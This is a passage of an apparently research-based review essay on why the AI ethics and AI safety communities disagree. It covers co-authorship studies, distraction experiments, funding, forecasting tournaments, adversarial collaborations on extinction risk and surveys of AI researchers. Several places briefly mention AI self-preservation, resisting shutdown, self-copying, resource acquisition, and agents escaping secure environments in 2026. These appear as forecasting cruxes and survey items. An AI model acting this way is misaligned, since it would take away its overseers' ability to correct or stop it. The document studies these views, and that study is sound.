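*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed the AI safety community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit group that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and risked thinking too much alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports similar criticism that ties to effective altruism and longtermism have made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded outside voices. But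 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI ethics has had no equivalent scholarly study, so we don't know whether AI safety is the more insular of the two.

Joint conferences and shared degree programmes could change many minds if people acquire their views within a field, but may change few if people already hold those views when they enter it. To find out which is the case, someone would have to question students before they chose a field and again several years later.

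### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers together. They took 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 9.5% with both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all of an author's papers.

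One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community. If researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to field, the figure would have been about 51%, judging by each community's share of the collaborations.

The method probably makes the separation look greater than it is:

- **Mixed authors.** Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Yet the published percentages fit together exactly if every collaborator belongs to either safety or ethics, which suggests that the calculation left mixed authors out or assigned them to a side. They are the people most likely to connect the fields.
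- **Shared labels.** Two people who write only with each other will always get the same label, because it comes from the same papers that link them. Some of the 83.1% is therefore built into the method. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this does not solve the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers.
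- **Keywords.** "Explainability" is on the safety list, although many ethics researchers study how to explain automated decisions to the people affected. "Jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its rules, is there too, and someone can study that without any fear of extinction.
- **Missing people.** Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of the total, because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. They also excluded preprints. Since AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and much of its newest work appears in preprints and blog posts, the study may miss many of the people most worried about extinction.

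The study's best-known finding is that the fields depend on a few people to connect them. According to the abstract, 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. When the ethics and safety labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people having many co-authors, which has little to do with ethics and safety.

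Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of researchers could be connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Such a chain connected 16.9% of pairs of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher, compared with 21.5% when the ethics and safety labels were assigned at random, which is a modest gap. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected even less often, at 15.0%.

None of this shows why the communities are separate. Researchers might work apart because they disagree, because they have different skills, as heart surgeons and dentists do, or because they have agreed to divide the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment, and warn that researchers can then miss problems involving both.

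### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In the quarrel of 2023, critics often charged that talk of extinction diverts attention from real harms. Some later versions of this charge are milder. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions, such as those about superintelligence, weaken AI governance.

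Häggström describes two ways that attention to AI safety might affect attention to AI ethics. If the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, attention to safety reduces the attention left for ethics. But a story about extinction might make people more interested in AI generally, and some of that interest could spill over to bias or privacy. We need evidence to know which effect is larger.

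The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening paragraphs that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

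The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. A dash means the experiment did not use that scale. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
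| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, we would still expect three or four to pass the usual test by chance.

The headlines made people take existential threats more seriously, and on most measures concern about immediate harms stayed the same or rose. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. A blogger went further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements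 Not Substitutes*, writing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

That claim is too strong, partly because participants rated each harm separately and could rate them all highly. Harms compete for attention only when people have to choose between them, and in the survey by Coleman and colleagues, extinction came near the bottom when people had to rank it against other issues. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing months of news coverage.

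Two earlier studies also found no sign of distraction. Daniel Friedrich surveyed 82 students for a four-week course project, *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* Those who answered questions about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias (regression coefficient 0.23), but asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety. In *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, Friedrich adds that people who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other, though the correlation was only 0.28 and the sample was tiny.

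Erich Grunewald, whose work Häggström also discusses, found that after the open letters of 2023, Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and critics such as Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before. He also estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for most topics, but negative for copyright and positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. ChatGPT had just made AI famous, however, so these findings can't rule out that interest in AI ethics would have grown even faster without the warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, and Friedrich's course was also part of that camp.

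### Money and regulators' time

Many researchers are competing for funding, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both near-term and long-term AI harms. Public concern is weak evidence about this competition because people can worry about both kinds of harm at once.

The available figures are patchy. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy provided most of the Center for AI Safety's support. A joint programme on AI ethics at MIT and Harvard received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, allocated roughly $34 million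 that year, 86% of it to AI. For AI ethics, Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants*, a guide from a company that serves grant applicants, describes a $500 million, five-year initiative that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched in October 2025.

These amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show which field is better funded, but they come largely from different donors. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped paying for AI safety, it would be more likely to spend the money on preventing pandemics than on making hiring fairer. Grunewald found that Ford and MacArthur were still funding AI ethics groups in 2023. Competition for a fixed pool of money is more plausible where both fields apply to the same source, such as a government research council.

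Regulators' time is one such shared resource, and the evidence is mixed on whether attention to extreme risks displaces attention to present harms. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks were about extreme ones. The organisers had explained that other bodies were better placed to handle present harms. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at about the same time, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Friedrich suggests that the pause letter may even have sped up the European Union's AI Act by prompting members of the European Parliament, who were sceptical about extinction, to write their own letter. The clearest case of displacement is the omission of bias and privacy from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

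Policies can also conflict directly. A commenter on Friedrich's post observed that some people who fear extinction have wanted only a few companies to develop advanced AI, since fewer competitors would reduce the pressure to race. That would concentrate power, one of the harms AI ethics researchers are trying to prevent. Friedrich replied that competition law and taxes could limit the damage.

Attention can also shift without anyone deliberately moving money. *Whose Safety?* describes how leading AI companies' published safety frameworks determine which tests people build, and how those tests influence which research gets funded and published. A researcher who studies racial bias could find it harder to get funded or published because the tests don't cover bias.

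Grunewald eventually decided that the argument about distraction was unimportant because the two sides can't agree on whether attention is misplaced until they agree roughly on how big the risks are. If the danger of extinction is negligible, any attention it gets is wasted, but if it is substantial, some attention ought to move to it.

### Suspicions about motives

Each side also has theories about why the other misjudges the risk. Häggström, who mainly sympathizes with AI safety, thinks that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk of extinction rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and that the explanations they do give are weak. Häggström therefore proposes three psychological causes for the dismissal, calling them the most speculative part of the essay.

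One possible explanation for the split is habit. Speakers on AI ethics often begin by joking that they won't be discussing *The Terminator*, perhaps to seem sensible, and someone who repeats the joke often enough may come to believe that the danger from AI is silly. Another is ideology. Häggström thinks that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone equally, and so accept even weak evidence that it won't happen. A third is that AI safety is partly to blame, because its longtermist arguments may have given the impression that the problem isn't urgent.

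Nobody has tested these conjectures, and their premise is doubtful. A person who finds an idea absurd has little reason to write a careful refutation, and may never have seen the best arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor did publish a detailed case against relying on estimates of extinction risk. The conjecture about ideology also fits Torres poorly. Häggström names Torres as an example, but Torres, as described earlier, had no trouble fitting extinction into a story about privilege.

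AI ethics researchers make similar charges in return. They trace AI safety to eugenics, as Gebru and Torres do, and also point to its funding. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or academics with disproportionate industry funding, and that much of it is hype that nobody can reproduce. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter, describes a tension between making AI safe and helping leading companies build more capable systems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought warnings of an AI apocalypse "sound closer to a religion than research". Häggström concedes part of this, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and then kept racing to build more powerful AI.

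Suspicion can affect how people quote each other. Hinton once told a reporter that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that the latter were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting the sentence without its ending, which made Hinton sound indifferent to present harms.

Even if all these charges were true, they would not tell us how dangerous AI is. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and an expert then warns you about it. If this expert would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 25%:

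**(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25**

You might then learn that the expert's salary depends on giving such warnings, so they would have given one 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then evidence of neither danger nor safety, so your estimate should go back to 10%, not to zero. You can still check any argument the expert gave, whoever pays them.

You would also be right to ignore the opinion of an ethics researcher who would call the danger science fiction whatever the evidence, but that opinion would give you no reason to be more afraid.

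## What surveys and structured debates show about the causes of disagreement

Some researchers have studied the dispute directly by bringing together people who disagree, asking them for numerical forecasts, and seeing what changes their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people make predictions, did this in 2022 and again in 2023. Both times, the two sides argued for weeks or months and hardly changed their views. But the people who doubted that AI would destroy humanity were mostly *superforecasters* (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments), not AI ethicists.

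### The tournament of 2022

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, and the rest were superforecasters. They predicted dozens of events, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

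The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. In the last two rows, "experts" means the AI experts.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

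According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. They often agreed about the near future of AI, however. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035. (AI models reached that standard in 2025, sooner than either group predicted.)

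Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. However, someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would make the same forecasts, so this pattern doesn't prove bias. The strongest believers also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. This is easier to explain, since someone whose colleagues mostly fear extinction may assume the fear is common.

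Recruitment may also explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement, including several participants, gave more mundane reasons why so few people changed their minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for replies.

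The estimates may depend heavily on the format used to express them. In a separate survey of the public, people who expressed the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among experts, who had usually considered the question before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

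### A closer debate

The institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, partly to answer critics who thought the tournament's participants had not engaged properly. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Forecasts from both groups appeared in earlier examples.

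The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Because they chose the two groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general. The project can only help explain why people with such different views continue to disagree.

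Over eight weeks the participants debated in an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

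| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end of the debate, the most worried sceptic gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. The debate itself therefore persuaded people even less than the table suggests.

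A sceptic might have given a low figure because a few people would probably survive somewhere, so Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%. The groups therefore disagreed about mass death, not only about whether a few people would survive. Since these forecasts are probabilities, differences in what the groups value can't directly explain the gap.

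### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap. The first was that the groups had misunderstood each other. At the end of the study, they asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the answers mostly matched. Both groups wrote that sceptics think it is hard to kill everybody and distrust theories without real examples. They also wrote that concerned people see rapid progress, no known way to make advanced AI pursue what people want, and companies with reasons to be careless.

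A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned participants' views left out one argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. This is the reverse of the sceptics' own favourite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Listing someone's arguments is also an easier test than seeing why they find them convincing.

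Still, misunderstanding can't explain much of a gap this large. Ezra Karger, who helped run both projects, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that there was no evidence the groups would have agreed even after 1,000 hours.

The result is less surprising when compared with other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new experiments together and learned when each side's theory held, whereas the forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news.

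### Events that would change their minds

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have been able to find a good *crux*, a question whose answer would change what one or both sides believed.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary people. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and they will agree on the chance of extinction.

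The real participants found nothing like this. They and the organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table shows some of the medians. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

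| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
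| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The first of these did the most to narrow the gap between opponents. The sceptic whom the organisers called Blake and the concerned participant they called Yael started 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If evaluators did not find them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Between them, the two gave the discovery a chance of roughly 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore expected a gap of about 21.5 points in 2030, only 5% smaller than before.

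So most of the expected agreement would come from these abilities not appearing. The concerned group would become a little less worried after several more years without them. The typical sceptic would become ten times as worried if they did appear, but thought this very unlikely. The AI agents that escaped from supposedly secure environments in 2026 showed related behaviour, but the question requires evaluators to find all three abilities "in the wild".

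The 5% figure may understate the importance of near-term events. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a higher chance would imply a present estimate above 0.1%. Sceptics therefore had to expect small changes. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how people would react to several surprises together.

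The two groups also wanted to know different things. Concerned participants cared most about whether anyone would learn to control advanced AI, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technology or of an AI actually seeking power. Even participants on the same side sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would affect the likelihood of catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Such growth might show that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

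For both groups, one of the most informative events was a change of mind among people like themselves. If leading safety researchers became much less worried, so would the concerned participants, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence than showing loyalty to their community. On that reading, the groups still differ over whose judgement is a reliable sign of new evidence, which is partly a matter of community.

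All these answers are people's guesses about how they would react in the future, and the guesses could be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two separate deadly events, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When they had an hour for a similar question, their median was 17%.

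### Harm this century or later

The evidence was better that the groups expected different things in the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Sceptics put the chance at 90% and concerned participants at 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

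The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay:

- **Leftover tasks.** Even if AI can do 95% of intellectual work, the rest may include important jobs that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars.
- **The physical world.** Power over resources requires capable robots, which may take much longer to develop than capable software.
- **Slow adoption.** People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or it may cost too much. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

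Participants also estimated the chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

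The rows do not add up exactly because they are medians of separate answers. Karger concluded that both groups worry about AI but disagree about when the danger will come.

The longer period only partly explains why the two groups' forecasts were closer over 1,000 years, because that question also covered more kinds of harm. The concerned group's forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its forecast for severe harm by the same date was less than five times theirs. Measured in percentage points, however, the broader definition widened the gap from about 20 to about 27, and the gap narrowed to 10 only over the longer period. The 1,000-year figures do not show that sceptics expect extinction at a later date, since the sceptics may mostly expect harms that people survive.

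The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one harm. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. Evidently, someone can doubt that AI will exterminate humanity and still think people might do great damage with it.

A disagreement about dates can easily look like one about values. At the 2% discount rate that economists typically recommend, a harm in 2045 counts for 69% as much as one today, and a harm in 2450 for about 0.02%. Two people who care equally about the future could therefore set very different priorities because they expect the harm at different times. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, thought the agreement on long-run danger supported many of the same precautions whichever group was right. That is true of precautions that take a long time to develop, but someone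 who expects the danger in 2450 could reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more about AI.

Some sceptics still wanted action now. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as they would to a 25% chance. People can agree on a policy even when their forecasts differ widely, as with the thresholds for precautions discussed earlier.

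### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups also disagreed about how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that reality rarely follows a theory. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

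A concerned participant with the alias Teshi thought the groups brought different defaults to the earlier five-step calculation. Sceptics assume success and list what would have to go wrong, while concerned people assume failure and list what would have to go right. More careful multiplication cannot show which default is correct.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary objected to calling this a worldview, since someone who trusts long arguments only when they are about AI may just be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another reader noted that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point out that it never has. The concerned group could therefore be using long arguments because their position requires them,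 not because they generally prefer theory.

In the tournament, people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which is some evidence that the disagreement extends beyond AI. Karger suggested that these people might see the world as generally more fragile. The correlation could also arise because some people rarely give probabilities below 1% on any subject. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by testing whether the same people trust long arguments about subjects where they have no stake, and whether such people forecast well.

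Weeks of theoretical argument did not shift the sceptics' views, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. The debate therefore supports differing standards of evidence as an explanation for the disagreement more than it supports misunderstanding.

### Familiarity with AI safety ideas

Unlike the superforecasters, many people who build AI have not read the case for concern, which could be why some of them dismiss it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals, mostly authors of machine-learning papers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Only about one in ten of the roughly 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

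Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Everyone who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
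| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

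Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that someone could switch it off, and that the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. These clusters are correlations between answers, which would also appear if people were spread evenly between the two views, so they do not prove that there are two separate camps.

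On average, safety researchers and academics gave similar answers about self-preservation, an idea central to many arguments for catastrophe. They differed much more about whether people could turn off a badly behaved system. Many academics seem to accept that AI may resist people but doubt that it would succeed. Roughly a fifth or more of respondents must also have agreed with both sides about catastrophic risks, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them and 43% thought they were overstated.

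Most participants did not know the safety literature well. Some 63% had never heard of, or knew only by name, *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, or ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

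Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. It is just as plausible that concern leads to familiarity, because people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to read about it. Safety researchers also learn the vocabulary for their jobs, which would create some correlation between familiarity and concern even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

To test the effect of reading, Field gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against Field's explanation. Its sceptics read and discussed the case for concern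 for a median of 80 hours, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. But they had already considered the subject in the tournament, so a newcomer might be easier to persuade.

### The missing comparison

These studies are better evidence about scepticism about extinction risk than about the split between AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers may have different reasons from superforecasters for doubting a catastrophe, and different views about what to do instead. Field's survey had no separate category for AI ethics. Its published percentages imply that only about eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the survey. One unusual respondent could noticeably change that group's average.

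Some of Field's participants raised concerns common in AI ethics. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another named slow harms to society, such as fake news and inequality. But neither the survey nor the adversarial collaboration asked people to weigh these concerns against extinction, so neither can show whether doubts about catastrophe lead someone to put present harms first.

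A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), put both kinds of harm on one scale. It surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which people usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions.

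A catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Because a harm could qualify without killing anyone, the figures are not comparable with forecasts of extinction. Averaging across all the experts also hides any difference in how ethics and safety researchers ranked the risks. To check for one, researchers would have to compare the two groups' answers and ask each group about probability, severity and whose suffering counts most.

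## Does making a risk feel closer change what people support?

Calderon and colleagues found that distance barely affects how abstractly people think, but people might still neglect a remote danger because it feels remote. If so, making the danger feel closer should increase support for action against it, however people picture it.

An experiment can show whether making a risk feel closer changes support only if it meets two conditions. First, the danger has to feel closer to participants afterwards. If it doesn't, unchanged support isn't evidence about the effect of distance. Second, participants shouldn't learn anything new about the danger, because new information could raise support by itself. Few experiments meet both conditions. Most are about climate change, a few are about AI, and none tested AI researchers.

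### Bringing climate change closer

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, a review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), found that most people in opinion polls already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. It found little support for campaigners' long-held assumption that people neglect climate change because it seems to happen later and elsewhere. The psychologist Ben Newell notes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* that the review covered 27 polls from around the world, and that in 1997 almost half of Americans thought climate change had already begun.

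People who saw climate change as more distant did not necessarily do less about it. In some studies, those who thought it would affect faraway places were more willing to support action. In the 30 experimental studies the review covered, trying to make climate change feel closer did not reliably increase action. For example, people who watched videos about local damage had much the same intentions as those who watched videos about damage far away.

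Van Valkengoed told Grist, an environmental news site, that people might underestimate how much others care about the climate partly because they wrongly believe the public sees climate change as distant. The AI camps could make a similar mistake if each assumes, without asking, that the other neglects a harm because it feels remote.

A newer review, *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026), gives the distance account more support. Across 40 correlational studies with 36,305 participants, people who felt more distant from climate change did less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. But in 34 experimental studies with 57,855 participants, reducing the distance had an effect of only 0.03 on the same scale.

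One explanation for the gap is that feeling distant from climate change doesn't cause inaction. People who care about the climate may follow news about it and so feel closer to it, or their politics may influence both how much they care and how close it feels. Another explanation is that the experiments hardly changed how distant climate change felt. If felt distance caused the whole correlation of 0.24, an experiment that shifted it by a quarter of a standard deviation would change action by about 0.03, which is what Langlais and colleagues found.

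Some evidence suggests that the experiments were this weak. An earlier paper by Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, *“Going the distance”?* (2024), observed that such experiments often fail to make climate change feel much closer, and *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* reports that these attempts change felt distance inconsistently. The 2026 review found larger effects when researchers reduced several kinds of distance at once. Under the best conditions, the effect on people's personal intentions exceeded 0.10, although this came from an exploratory analysis.

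Studies of messages that stress when consequences will happen give similarly small results. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception* (Huang and Xu, 2024) combined experiments that stressed either the early or the late consequences of a recommended behaviour. Stressing early consequences slightly increased people's sense of risk (a correlation of 0.10) and their intention to act (0.07), but not their attitudes. *Persuasive effects of temporal framing in health messaging* (Wang, Thier and colleagues, 2023) also found an effect on intentions but none on attitudes or behaviour. Support for a policy is closer to an attitude than to an intention to act, so these results suggest that stressing that the danger is near may do little to win support for AI policy.

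### Doubt at a distance, fear up close

Defenders of construal level theory can also say that it never predicted that making a risk feel closer would increase support. Brügger (2020), in *Understanding the psychological distance of climate change*, complains that climate researchers have often used the theory in ways that don't fit its original form. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, interpret the theory as predicting that closeness changes what people base a decision on, without making them more willing to act overall.

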